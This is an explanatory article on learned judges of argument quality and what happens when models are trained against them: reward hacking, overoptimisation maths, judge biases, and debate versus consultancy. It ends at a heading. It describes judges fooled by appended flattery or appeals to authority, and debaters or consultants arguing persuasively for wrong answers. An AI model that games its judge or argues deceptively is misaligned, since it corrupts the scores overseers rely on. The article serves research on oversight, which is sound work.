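# Learned judges of argument quality: what happens when AI models are trained to satisfy them

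## What learned judges of arguments are and how models are trained against them

A *learned judge* is an AI model that scores arguments or answers in place of a human judge or an answer key. Developers use learned judges to grade the output of other models and to train those models. A model called the *policy* writes an argument, the judge scores it, and training then adjusts the policy so that its later arguments score higher. Because the score is only an estimate of how good an argument is, training can raise the score without improving the arguments.

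### Why use a learned judge

For some tasks, a short program can check whether an answer is right, as with a maths problem that has a known solution or code that comes with tests. Most arguments can't be checked this way. There is no list of correct answers to whether a city should ban cars from its centre, and readers disagree even about what a good argument on the question would look like. In *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models*, Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues (2024) write that the main obstacles to assessing arguments are that there are many notions of quality and that people perceive quality subjectively.

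People can rate arguments themselves, and for small collections they do, but it is slow. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) uses a collection of 1,271 arguments on 20 topics. Ranking them took 13,952 comparisons by crowdworkers, with only one worker judging each pair. Training needs far more judgements. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes runs of thousands or even millions of batches, with an update to the policy after each one. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, also point out that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), which is too long for people to judge quickly.

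Learned judges come in several kinds. An *argument-quality scorer* learns from human ratings of how good or convincing arguments are. A *persuasiveness reward model* learns to predict how much a message will change a reader's belief. (A *reward model* is any model whose score is used as the reward in training.) An *LLM judge* is a general-purpose language model that a developer prompts to grade, accept or reject an answer, or to compare two answers.

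Many LLM judges are *reference-free*, meaning they see the answer but not the correct solution. They sometimes accept wrong answers, and the share they accept is their *false-positive rate*. Measuring this rate requires *gold labels*, which are trusted verdicts on correctness that researchers keep out of training. Much of the evidence comes from mathematics because gold labels are easy to get there. Brown-Cohen and Kenton chose competition problems largely for that reason, although most of the tasks they care about have no answer key.

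### Sound, convincing, highly scored

A *sound* argument has true premises that support its conclusion. A convincing argument moves the people who read it, and a highly scored one gets a large number from a judge. It is easy to slide between these, so here is an invented case where they come apart:

> Last year the city put speed cameras at the twenty junctions with the most crashes. Crashes there have since fallen by a third, and nothing else about the junctions has changed. So the cameras work, and every month we wait to install them elsewhere leads to more deaths.

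Even if the figures are accurate, the argument gives little reason to think the cameras work, though they may well. The city picked the twenty worst junctions because they had just had a bad year. Part of a bad year is bad luck, so crashes there would probably have fallen without cameras. Most readers would still accept the argument.

Ocampo and colleagues use a framework from argumentation theory that divides argument quality into three dimensions. Logical quality concerns whether the premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient for the conclusion. Rhetorical quality concerns whether the argument can persuade its audience. Dialectical quality concerns whether it helps resolve a disagreement, for instance by answering counterarguments. The camera argument does well rhetorically, but its premises are not sufficient for its conclusion. If the people whose ratings trained a scorer missed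 this flaw, the scorer could not have learned to detect it from their ratings.

Judges can also give high scores to text that would convince hardly anyone. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) found that leading reward models gave high scores to responses without punctuation and to responses with random text in the middle. When a judge's score rises without a matching rise in real quality, researchers call it *judge exploitation* or *reward hacking*. Although these terms suggest a scheming policy, selecting whatever scores highest is enough to cause the problem.

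### How to optimise against a judge

*Optimisation pressure* is how hard a developer pushes the policy towards high scores, whether by selecting among its answers or by training it.

The simpler way is selection. In *best-of-N*, the policy writes N answers to the same prompt, the judge scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the policy. A larger N puts more optimization pressure on the judge's score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used up to 60,000 answers per prompt. A developer can also train the policy on the highest-scoring answers, a method known as rejection sampling, so that it writes similar answers in fewer attempts.

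Reinforcement learning changes the policy directly. The policy writes answers, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm makes answers that did better than average more likely and the others less likely. Then the policy writes new answers and the cycle repeats. Left alone, this can carry the policy a long way from ordinary text, so developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The policy then learns to maximise the average, over its own answers, of

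R(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, R is the judge's score, π and π₀ are the probabilities that the policy and the starting model give to the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the *KL divergence* between the two models, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes the penalty as mainly a way to keep the policy's answers close to the kind of text the judge learned from, where the judge makes smaller errors.

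Lambert derives the exact solution for the ideal policy under this penalty. It multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(R/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If one answer scores two points above another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of about 7 when β = 1 and about 55 when β = 0.5. A weaker penalty therefore pushes the model harder toward high-scoring answers, and the factor is the same whether the two points come from better evidence or from a flaw in the judge.

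Preference training skips the scoring loop. The developer collects pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair marked as better, and trains the policy to raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, compared with the starting model. The best-known version, direct preference optimisation, has the same penalised objective as reinforcement learning. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a preference between two answers depends only on the gap between their scores. With no gap, each answer wins half the time, and with a gap of one point, the higher-scoring answer wins about 73 per cent of the time. A learned judge can mark the pairs in place of people, and Lambert reports that many developers now use LLM judges for this. In the basic version the pairs are fixed in advance, so the policy does not write new answers during training that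 the judge could misgrade. The policy still learns from any mistakes the judge made in marking the pairs, and Lambert notes that these methods are still prone to overoptimisation.

### Choosing on a noisy score

How much harm does an imperfect judge do? The simplest case is worth working through, because the answer is milder than one might expect.

Suppose a policy writes 100 arguments on one question, and the judge's score for each is its quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent and normally distributed with mean zero; quality has variance 1 and error has variance 4. The judge's errors are therefore typically twice as large as the real variation in quality, so its scores are only a weak guide to quality.

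The variances of independent quantities add up, so the scores have variance 5 and a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24. The largest of 100 normal draws lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The winning argument therefore scores about 2.5 × 2.24 ≈ 5.6. To see how much of that is quality, Gao and colleagues give a rule for this case: multiply the score by quality's share of the total variance, here one fifth. The winner has about 1.1 points of quality and 4.5 points of error. The same sum for other values of N gives:

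| Arguments drawn | Winner's score | Quality | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 2.75 |
| 100 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 |
| 1,000 | 7.25 | 1.45 | 5.80 |
| 10,000 | 8.61 | 1.72 | 6.89 |

The 5.6 greatly overstates the winner's quality, but the winner is still better than an average argument, and every row improves on the one above it. A perfect judge would have found an argument with a quality of about 2.5, so the noise removes more than half of the possible gain but does no other harm.

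Economists call the gap between the winner's score and its quality the *winner's curse*. Arbuzov (2026) explains in *Decision System Engineering* that the highest of several noisy bids in an auction tends to be an overestimate. The twenty junctions in the camera argument are another example, since the city chose them using a noisy count. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the gap in language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the rewrite that scores best on a small test. With 16 test items, the best rewrite's true lead over the average of its batch was between 1 and 51 per cent of its measured lead, depending on the setting.

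If a judge's errors are independent of argument quality, selecting for high scores cannot push average quality below its starting point, because a better argument always has at least as good a chance of a top score as a worse one. But quality can fall back to that starting point if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly so. Kwa and colleagues prove that the very highest scores then come almost entirely from errors, so the selected answers are on average no better than where they began. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed. More importantly here, they think the errors of real judges are probably not independent of quality.

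Quality can fall below its starting point only if the arguments the judge overrates tend to be weaker. This could happen if arguments had a length limit and the judge overrated vivid anecdotes, because each anecdote would take the place of a sentence of evidence. Quality and error would then have a negative covariance, c. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) give quality's share of a high score as (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) when quality and error are normally distributed, where a is the variance of quality and b that of error. They assume that quality varies more than error, which makes the share always positive. With variances of 1 for quality and 4 for error, the share is (1 + c)/(5 + 2c), which is negative when c is below −1.

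A mild trade-off reduces the gain in quality but doesn't reverse it. At c = −0.5, the judge's top choice out of 100 arguments still gains about 0.6 points of quality. At c = −1.5, quality's share of the score is minus one quarter. The top choice then scores about 3.5, made up of 4.4 points of error and −0.9 points of quality, so it is worse than an argument drawn at random.

Training can create such a trade-off even where the starting model's answers showed none. Best-of-N selects among answers that the starting model might have written anyway, while reinforcement learning moves the policy towards answers that it would almost never have written, for which the link between quality and error may be quite different. Independent normal noise alone does not seem to explain what happens in practice, since Gao and colleagues saw quality rise and then fall as the judge's score kept climbing.

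### Where opinions divide

Training against a learned judge would need few precautions if arguing to win already favoured the truth, for example because false claims are harder to defend. Five competing views are less optimistic.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton hypothesize that any fixed judge ends up rewarding plausible errors once models are trained against it hard enough. One approach is to combine several judges into an *ensemble* with a single joint score. This averages away the errors that the judges make independently but not, as Arbuzov stresses, the ones they share. Bukharin and colleagues add answers that fool the judge to its training data, on the view that it can learn to resist them. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's own remedy is *debate*, in which one model argues, another attacks the argument, and a judge decides. Some hold that people must keep checking the judge, at least through *spot checks*,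 in which they review a sample of what it has scored.

Much of the disagreement comes down to three questions of fact:

- Does training for persuasion make arguments less accurate? If accuracy and persuasiveness rise together, the hopeful view needs little help.
- Does a better judge prevent exploitation, or only delay it? Ensembles and resistant judges are worth much more if they prevent it.
- Do findings from mathematics hold for arguments with no answer key? Debate and its rivals have mostly had their tests where gold labels exist, and the arguments that people most want judged are elsewhere.

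## How argument scorers and prompted judges work, and what they measure

An argument-quality scorer learns from human ratings, so what it measures depends on the question the raters answered. An LLM judge needs no ratings, and the wording of its prompt largely determines what it measures.

### From a question to a label

In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), Toledo, Gretz and colleagues gathered 6,257 short arguments on 11 subjects, including flu vaccination and autonomous cars, for an IBM service that builds a narrative out of arguments from the public. Between 15 and 17 crowdworkers read each argument and said whether, leaving their own opinion aside, they would recommend that a friend preparing a speech on that side of the question use it exactly as it stood. An argument's score is the share of workers who said yes.

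The team also showed workers two arguments for the same side and asked which one most people would prefer. Comparing two arguments is easier than scoring one, but there are far more pairs than arguments. For example, 500 arguments on one side of a question form 124,750 pairs. The team labelled about 14,000 pairs, choosing those whose individual scores differed by at least 0.2 and whose lengths differed by no more than a fifth.

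Workers agreed more when comparing pairs of arguments than when rating single ones. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), averaged 0.42 for pairs and only 0.1 for single ratings. Part of that gap comes from leaving out the close pairs. The workers who gave single ratings disagreed about what makes an argument good. They weren't just careless, since they agreed well, at 0.69, on which side each argument took.

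*A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (Gretz, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) applied the same yes-or-no question about the speech to 30,497 arguments on 71 topics, with ten workers per argument. One of its two scoring methods weights each vote by how well that worker tends to agree with the others. If seven workers with a reliability of 0.15 say yes and three with a reliability of 0.05 say no, the score is 1.05/1.20, or about 0.88, where a plain count would give 0.7. This reduces the influence of careless workers, but it would do the same to a worker who kept noticing flaws that the others missed.

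### From labels to a scorer

Both teams built their scorers on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Gretz and colleagues gave it the topic and the argument and trained it to output a number between 0 and 1, minimizing the squared difference between that number and the label. On 15 topics not used in training, its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the labels, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Ranking the arguments by length alone gave a correlation of 0.21. The earlier scorer from Toledo and colleagues had a correlation of 0.42 on its own, smaller dataset.

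The scorer's correlation of 0.52 is held down partly by noise in the labels. When Gretz and colleagues split the ten votes on each argument into two random halves, the scores from the two halves had a correlation of only 0.42. By the standard Spearman–Brown formula, the reliability of all ten votes is (2 × 0.42)/(1 + 0.42), or about 0.59. Even a perfect prediction of what a huge crowd would say could therefore reach a correlation of only √0.59, or about 0.77, with these labels. Dividing 0.52 by 0.77 gives the scorer a correlation of roughly 0.68 with that crowd's judgment. The noisy judge in the worked example above has a correlation of 0.45 with quality, so this scorer looks better, provided that quality means what a crowd would recommend.

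The labels also separate good arguments from bad ones more reliably than good ones from slightly better ones. New workers preferred the higher-scoring argument in 66 per cent of pairs whose labels differed by 0.25 or less, and in 90 per cent of pairs whose labels differed by between 0.5 and 0.75. Training a policy relies heavily on the finer distinction, because once the policy has improved, most of its arguments are fairly good.

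### What the label leaves out

Toledo and colleagues looked at the cases where their models were most confidently wrong. The models tended to fail when a strong argument had typos or clumsy phrasing. They also failed on arguments that were off-topic, too provocative or without grounds. In one pair against compulsory flu vaccination, the workers preferred a plain appeal to parents' responsibility, but the model selected an argument that evolution vaccinates the body automatically and that everyone is better off without those who died.

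A list of what a quality label could contain helps show what it misses. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017) compiled one from argumentation theory in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*. It has 15 dimensions, including overall quality, and breaks the logical, rhetorical and dialectical sides of quality into finer parts. "Local" dimensions concern a single argument and its premises, while "global" ones concern its place in the wider discussion. Three experts rated 320 arguments on each dimension.

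| Side of quality | Main dimension | Finer dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Cogency | Local acceptability, local relevance, local sufficiency |
| Rhetoric | Effectiveness | Clarity, credibility, appropriateness, emotional appeal, arrangement |
| Dialectic | Reasonableness | Global acceptability, global relevance, global sufficiency |

Because the truth of a premise is often unclear, the theorists require that premises be worthy of belief for the audience rather than true. A cogent argument can therefore rest on a false premise. This means a perfect score for logic in this scheme would not guarantee that an argument is sound.

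Gretz and colleagues checked their labels against this list. Three experts rated 100 arguments on ten of the dimensions, from 1 to 3, without seeing the crowd's scores. The fifth of the arguments that the crowd scored highest got better expert ratings on every dimension than the fifth it scored lowest. The gap was widest for global relevance (0.72 points) and effectiveness (0.64). High labels thus mostly went to arguments that were relevant to the issue and seemed likely to persuade. The experts didn't rate reasonableness, credibility, emotional appeal, appropriateness or arrangement, so the check can't show how the labels relate to those.

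The labels carry some information about logic, but only a limited amount, because arguments had to fit in 210 characters. That left little room for evidence and almost none for answering an objection. The labels also don't record whether anyone changed their mind, which is what persuasiveness reward models try to predict.

### How a prompted judge works

An LLM judge works from written instructions, and Hu (2026) prints a full set in *ARGUS*. ARGUS is a system that writes persuasive arguments, and Hu used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to compare its arguments with those from simpler methods.

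In *absolute scoring*, the judge reads one argument at a time. Hu's prompt tells the model that it is an expert evaluator and gives it a *rubric*, or list of criteria: persuasiveness, coherence, factual accuracy, appeal to universal values, a balance of logic, emotion and credibility, and whether the argument takes its assigned side. The model then gives an overall score out of 5, which the prompt describes as a holistic judgement and not an average. An argument that scores below 3 for taking its assigned side can get no more than 2 overall.

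In *pairwise comparison*, the judge sees two arguments for the same side and scores each out of 10. A judge may favour an argument because of its position in the prompt, so Hu ran every comparison in both orders and averaged each argument's scores. An argument won only if it led by more than half a point. If argument A scores 7.8 to B's 7.0 when A comes first, and 7.0 to B's 7.2 when A comes second, the averages are 7.4 for A and 7.1 for B. A leads by only 0.3, so the result is a tie. Hu then converted the wins and losses into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

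Scores and direct comparisons can disagree. When GPT-5-mini wrote the arguments on one dataset, one rival method scored highest for persuasiveness and another for factual accuracy, but ARGUS came out ahead in the direct comparisons.

Hu's rubric emphasizes rhetoric, with half of its criteria concerning the argument's appeal to an audience. The coherence criterion covers logical structure and smooth transitions, and the accuracy criterion covers whether the claims are true and supported, but no criterion covers whether the premises are sufficient for the conclusion. Neither prompt supplies sources for checking facts, so the model must rely largely on what it already knows. The speed-camera argument, with its accurate figures and clear structure, could score well on this rubric unless the model identified the flaw without being asked to look for one. A different rubric could include a criterion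 for sufficiency, and developers can use scores from any rubric as training rewards.

### How far judges agree with people

Human judgments are a difficult standard to measure argument scorers against, because people agree so little with each other. In Hu's study, three students ranked arguments from ARGUS and competing systems, and their rankings had an average Kendall's tau of 0.24. Ignoring ties, this means two students put a pair of arguments in the same order about 62 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

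*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) found even less agreement between people. Two people picked the same argument as more persuasive in 56 per cent of cases, while an LLM judge matched the majority choice in 72 per cent. A majority vote is less noisy than a single vote and therefore easier to match, so these figures don't show that the model is a better judge than a person. A fairer test removes one person from the group and compares both that person's choices and the model's with everyone else's. The model did at least as well as the person in 84 per cent of these comparisons.

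Results on separate dimensions of quality are more modest. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues, 2024) reported moderately high agreement between LLMs and experts on most dimensions of the 2017 taxonomy. Ocampo and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models on logic, rhetoric and dialectic. The best model had a correlation of 0.47 with the human rankings and agreed with people 53 per cent of the time.

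LLM judges have mixed results on longer and more specialised texts. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) used more than 600 debate speeches that many people had rated. The strongest LLM judges often ranked the speeches as people did but gave lower scores throughout. A constant offset doesn't affect comparisons between two speeches, but it matters if there is a fixed pass mark. In *BriefMe* (2025), a study of legal writing, an LLM judge scored legal arguments from 1 to 5, and raters then marked how good the scores were. For the argument-completion task, they gave the judge's scores an average of 4.9, compared with 3.1 to 4.3 for scores from human assessors. These human studies were small.

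The agreement nearly disappears when the question is whether one particular person changed their mind. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used data from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change it. The study took 3,016 pairs of replies from 2,262 posts, each pairing a reply that had changed the poster's mind with one that had not, and asked eight models to judge each reply in the role of the original poster. Kappa ranged from 0.08 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.18 for GPT-5.5, and the models were wrong in 41 to 46 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

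Some of this failure comes from the task itself, since a good reply can fail to persuade a stubborn poster. But some of the models' mistakes were systematic. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite mostly erred by accepting replies that had failed, and GLM-4.7 by rejecting replies that had succeeded. The models still agreed with one another considerably more than with people.

### Biases before any training

People and models both tend to favour longer arguments. Toledo and colleagues found that choosing the longer argument in a pair identified the winner 76 per cent of the time in an older dataset of arguments from web forums. In their own pairs, which they had matched for length, the same method was right 55 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues found that length had a similar effect on people and models judging replies on ChangeMyView. The odds ratio was 1.46 for people and 1.36 for models, where a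 ratio above 1 means that longer replies did better.

Favoring longer arguments needn't be an error, because a longer argument can hold more evidence. But in their 2024 survey of the field, Wachsmuth and colleagues call length a questionable predictor of quality. When length and quality go together in the ratings used to train a scorer, training can't separate the effect of one from the other.

Chen and colleagues report that models respond more than people to formatting such as bullet points, but their own figures hardly support it. The odds ratios are almost identical, 1.06 for people and 1.05 for models, and only the second passes the test of statistical significance, with eight models' judgements behind it. Other differences are clearer:

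- **Confidence:** replies with more words like "certainly" did slightly better with people but made no reliable difference to models.
- **Credibility and emotion:** models gave more weight than people to signs of credibility, such as expertise or cited authorities, and less to emotional appeals.
- **Novelty:** people favoured replies that brought in new material, while models favoured replies that stayed close to the wording of the original post.

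The wording of the prompt also affects the models' judgments. When Chen and colleagues asked the models to observe the exchange from outside instead of playing the poster, every model became harder to persuade.

Hu found a similar split in the comments of the students who ranked the arguments. The students valued vivid narration and a natural style, and described some clear but flat arguments as "correct but rigid". The LLM judges put more weight on complete structure, explicit reasoning and density of evidence. However, a text can look dense with evidence without having the substance.

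*Label Over Logic?* (2026) had people and models assess comments, some of them fallacious, that were labelled as written by a human, an AI or both. The labels biased people more than models. But all the models reported high confidence even about fallacious comments, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was slightly more confident about those than about the others, so a judge's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether a comment is fallacious.

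Nobody can say whether a judge that prefers credible-sounding replies on ChangeMyView is making a mistake, but in mathematics it plainly would be, since an appeal to authority can't make a wrong solution right. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used this to test LLM judges in *Can You Trick the Grader?*. They had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate mistakes to questions from six maths benchmarks, and asked the judges to score them from 0 to 5. They then added persuasive remarks of seven types, including flattery, pleas for pity and claims of expert approval, without changing the mathematics.

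The remarks often raised the scores. The largest increase in one judge's average on one benchmark was 8 per cent, from 3.88 to 4.19, but the typical effect was smaller. Across the four judges that Hwang and colleagues report in most detail, an appeal to authority raised the average score in 18 of 24 combinations of judge and benchmark, by 2.5 per cent where it did so. Pleas for pity raised the average in only 7 of the 24. Some remarks lowered scores instead, and GPT-4o's average fell by as much as 6.5 per cent in response to claims that most people agreed with the solution.

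The scores given before any persuasive remarks were added may be more worrying. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the flawed solutions averages between 3.88 and 4.40 out of 5, and GPT-4o, the strictest of the four, gave between 2.58 and 3.29. Some of these marks may be fair credit for partly correct work, as the solutions had to follow a coherent line of reasoning. Still, overrating fluent wrong answers seems to have raised the scores far more than the added remarks did.

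The effect persisted when the format or the judge changed. In pairwise comparison, adding persuasive remarks to one of two solutions raised its share of wins from 36 per cent to as much as 42 per cent. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. Telling the judge to ignore persuasion helped against some types of remark but not others. Asking it to reason before scoring tended to make things worse, because the persuasive language carried over into the reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning can also fail to reach an answer. On *ArgBench* (2026), a collection of tests on argumentation, the model Qwen3-32b got stuck in unfinished loops on 76 per cent of the argument-quality items.

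Hwang and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, and newer judges may do better. A rise of a tenth of a point would hardly matter to someone grading a single answer, but training can magnify its effect. Under the drift penalty described above, with β = 0.1, an extra tenth of a point makes the answer with the remark about 2.7 times as likely, relative to the same answer without it.

### Early uses of scorers as rewards

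Researchers have already trained policies against scorers of arguments. Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback*, wanted a model that could rewrite abusive or overheated arguments from online discussions. They had no collection of good rewrites to learn from, but they did have a classifier that people's labels had taught to recognise inappropriate arguments. The reward for a rewrite was

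r = α · similarity + (1 − α) · appropriateness

where a second model measured how close the rewrite stayed to the original in meaning, and α set the balance between the two. The team subtracted the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, a version of Meta's LLaMA that could follow instructions.

Before this training, the classifier accepted 62 per cent of the rewrites as appropriate. When the reward counted only appropriateness, acceptance rose to 96 per cent, but measured similarity to the original fell from 0.62 to 0.25. When the reward weighted appropriateness and similarity equally, acceptance was 83 per cent and similarity was 0.47.

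When the model was trained with appropriateness as the only reward, human raters found its rewrites more appropriate. Their rating rose from 3.22 to 3.77 on a five-point scale, slightly above the 3.60 they gave to rewrites by people. In a separate ranking of six versions, this model came first 45 per cent of the time. With equal weights, the results were mixed. The classifier's acceptance rate rose by 21 percentage points, but the human rating for appropriateness fell from 3.22 to 3.15, while the ranking showed a small improvement over the starting model. The evidence for judge exploitation here is therefore weak, but the classifier clearly overstated the gain.

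The model that raters liked best also preserved the least of the original meaning, scoring 2.65 out of 5, compared with 4.17 before training. Raters noticed that it occasionally neutralised an argument or reversed its stance, for instance by changing a single "not", mostly when the argument was short. Ziegenbein and colleagues note that their raters judged as readers, and that the original writers might have judged differently.

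## The view that arguing to win favours the truth

If false claims are harder to defend than true ones, developers can reward models for winning arguments and expect the arguments to become more truthful. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a training method that relies on this assumption. The method is meant for questions too hard for people to judge unaided, where an answer may contain a flaw that the judge would miss. It rewards a second model for pointing out the flaw.

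### The debate game

Two models each answer the same question. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and then a person decides which of them said the most useful true things. Only one can win. In Irving and colleagues' example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If both models play well, the debate goes straight to the deciding point, without the judge hearing everything there is to say about beaches and weather.

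Each model picks its own answer, and both may pick the same one, so neither has to lie. But most experiments assign one debater the wrong answer to measure how often a debater can win by lying.

The central claim is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This holds only if, whenever one model says something false, the other can find a reply that exposes the falsehood to this particular judge in the remaining turns, and the liar has no comeback that wins the judge over again. A flaw that the opponent finds but the judge can't recognise doesn't count against the liar.

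Irving and colleagues hope that, if the claim is true, neither model could gain by being dishonest. Training models against copies of themselves (*self-play*) might then settle on truthful argument. They treat the claim as an empirical one that could hold in some settings and fail in others.

### What the complexity-theory analogy proves

Complexity theory sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, such a judge can answer the questions in the class P. If a model gives it solutions to check, it can answer those in NP. If two models with unlimited computing power debate perfectly for a polynomial number of turns, it can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a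 computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially long.

Their example of counting primes shows how a weak judge can do this. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are up to 2³⁰, or about a billion. She must also give counts for the lower and upper halves of that range. If her total is wrong and the two counts add up to it, at least one of them must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 30 splits only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge has done some addition and tested one number instead of about a billion. If Alice's total was right, she can give correct counts at every split, and Bob can't win.

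The theorem allows a different judge for each problem, and the judge in this example never makes a mistake. Human and learned judges are fallible, and the proof does not imply that perfect play in front of them favours the truth. Irving and colleagues call the results only analogies. They worry in particular about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion.

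The example also depends on a question that splits into parts that are each right or wrong. The case for banning cars from a city centre would combine several pieces of weak evidence, none of which settles it alone. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters could state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack only the overconfident ones, but say this would need experiments.

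The 2018 framework assumed that an honest debater could carry out exponentially long computations. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed versions in which the honest side needs only polynomially many steps, even against a dishonest opponent with exponentially many. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that debaters still have considerable freedom even when the verdict is right. In the protocol they analyse, a debater reports a probability at each step, and a judge settling a dispute overrules only errors above a certain size, so the debater can misstate every probability by less than that and still win. More generally, a debater can win with true statements while choosing which ones to present and how to frame them.

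### Tests in which only the debaters see the evidence

Language models in 2018 could not debate well enough to test the idea, so Irving and colleagues used images of handwritten digits. Their judge, a classifier that saw only six pixels of each image, named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. Two players then took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest player won on 88.9 per cent of images, where a win meant beating all nine possible lies. When the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance, the figure fell to 74.4 per cent.

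The lies that worked mostly claimed the digit was an 8 or a 9. The players could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so the honest player could not show a gap where an 8 would have a stroke.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran the test in natural language in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their judge chose between two answers to a hard question about a science-fiction story it could not read. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo, which could read the story, each argued for one answer over three rounds. They could quote the story, and a tool marked whether each quotation appeared in it. To make the debaters more persuasive, Khan and colleagues used best-of-N selection: they generated 16 versions of each argument and chose the one that another model predicted would do best with the judge.

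| What the judge had | LLM judge correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 48% | 60% |
| One model arguing for an assigned answer | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

An LLM judge that could read the story was right 92.5 per cent of the time, so debate closed about three fifths of the gap in accuracy between guessing and reading the story.

The team also varied how persuasive the debaters were by building twenty of them from four models, with different amounts of selection and revision. The debaters competed in a tournament. They were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for those that won more. When each debater then argued against a copy of itself on new questions, the judge reached more accurate verdicts with the more persuasive debaters. This result is the most direct support for rewarding persuasion.

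However, the debaters may have been unusually bad at defending wrong answers. Their developers had trained them partly for honesty, and Khan and colleagues noticed that the models often conceded when assigned a wrong answer to defend. A model trained only to win might not concede like this.

### Why a lone advocate does worse

The middle row of the table shows *consultancy*. One model, the consultant, argues for an answer assigned by the researchers, which is right half the time. The judge may ask questions, but nobody argues the other side. Michael and colleagues introduced this arrangement in 2023 as a baseline for debate. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), people made many of their errors in consultancy because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A policy that gets its reward from a persuasiveness reward model is in much the same position, since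 it too argues unopposed.

More persuasive consultants, by contrast, made Khan and colleagues' judge less accurate. As the consultants selected from more drafts, those arguing for wrong answers gained more persuasiveness than those arguing for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models already argued well for right answers, so selection had more room to find deceptive arguments for wrong ones.

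Some of this fall is arithmetic. Suppose a consultant argues for the right answer in 50 cases out of 100, and the judge agrees with it in 80. Even if the judge accepts all 50 right answers, it must also accept 30 wrong ones, so it can be right in at most 70 cases. If it always agrees, it is right in 50. In a debate one side has to lose, so two very persuasive debaters don't force accuracy down in this way. Part of debate's lead over consultancy therefore comes from the decision to make consultants argue for the wrong answer half the time.

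### Tasks where nothing is hidden

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks, including maths, logic, science and questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro acted as the debaters and consultants, and the judges were mostly weaker models. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but Kenton, Siegel and colleagues consider consultancy a weak baseline. A harder test is whether judges do better with a debate than when they answer the question alone.

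In the three tasks with a hidden article, it did for every judge except the weakest. Letting the judge read the article worked better still. In the text tasks with nothing hidden, the results were mixed:

- GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with a debate than alone.
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference.
- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse with a debate.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, also did worse.

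More persuasive debaters raised accuracy on the hidden-article tasks, though by less than in Khan and colleagues' study, and had no clear effect on the other tasks. One explanation is that debate helps mainly by giving the judge information, so it helps less when the judge already has all the information and lacks only the ability to reason about it.

Kenton and colleagues also tested a more realistic form of consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it would have given anyway. The model chose correctly on 71 to 88 per cent of questions, depending on the task, and the judge was about as convinced by its wrong choices as by its right ones. When an opponent argued for the other answer, the judge rejected far more of the wrong choices, but also a few more of the right ones. On the hidden-article tasks, this made debate less accurate overall than consultancy, because the model was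 usually right and agreeing with it was a good policy. The wrong choices matter more in training than that average suggests, because a judge that rewards them as readily as right ones will reinforce the model's existing mistakes.

### Training the debaters

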